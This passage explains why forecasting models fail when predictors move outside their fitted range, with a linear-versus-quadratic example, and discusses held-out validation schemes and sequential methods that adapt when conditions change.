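Forecasts can also fail when the process stays the same but the predictors move outside their old range. Suppose an outcome equals half the square of a predictor plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we have 100 observations with predictor values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The curve is nearly straight in that range. A fitted straight line has an expected sum of squared errors of 102.1 on 100 new observations from the same range, compared with 103 for a fitted quadratic. If the predictor then rises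 to 5, the line's forecast is typically wrong by about 10. The quadratic has the right form, but its forecast is typically wrong by about 27 because the original data barely determine its curvature. AIC correctly favours the line for predictions between 0 and 1, but it doesn't measure how badly either model predicts at 5.

Analysts can partly check for such failures by choosing held-out data that resemble the intended use. If a model will forecast next year, they can fit it to earlier years and score it on later ones. If it will be used in new hospitals, they can hold out one hospital at a time. These tests are noisier than tests on random splits, because ten hospitals provide only ten examples of a new hospital, however many patients each has. They also cover only changes that resemble past ones.

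Some sequential methods remain valid when conditions change. For instance, Coelho's confidence limits for a score difference don't assume that the outcomes keep the same distribution. But they estimate which forecaster has been better on average so far, and that forecaster may not be better next month. Van Erven and colleagues' method of switching between models adapts when a different model starts to forecast better, but only after enough new outcomes have arrived to reveal the change.
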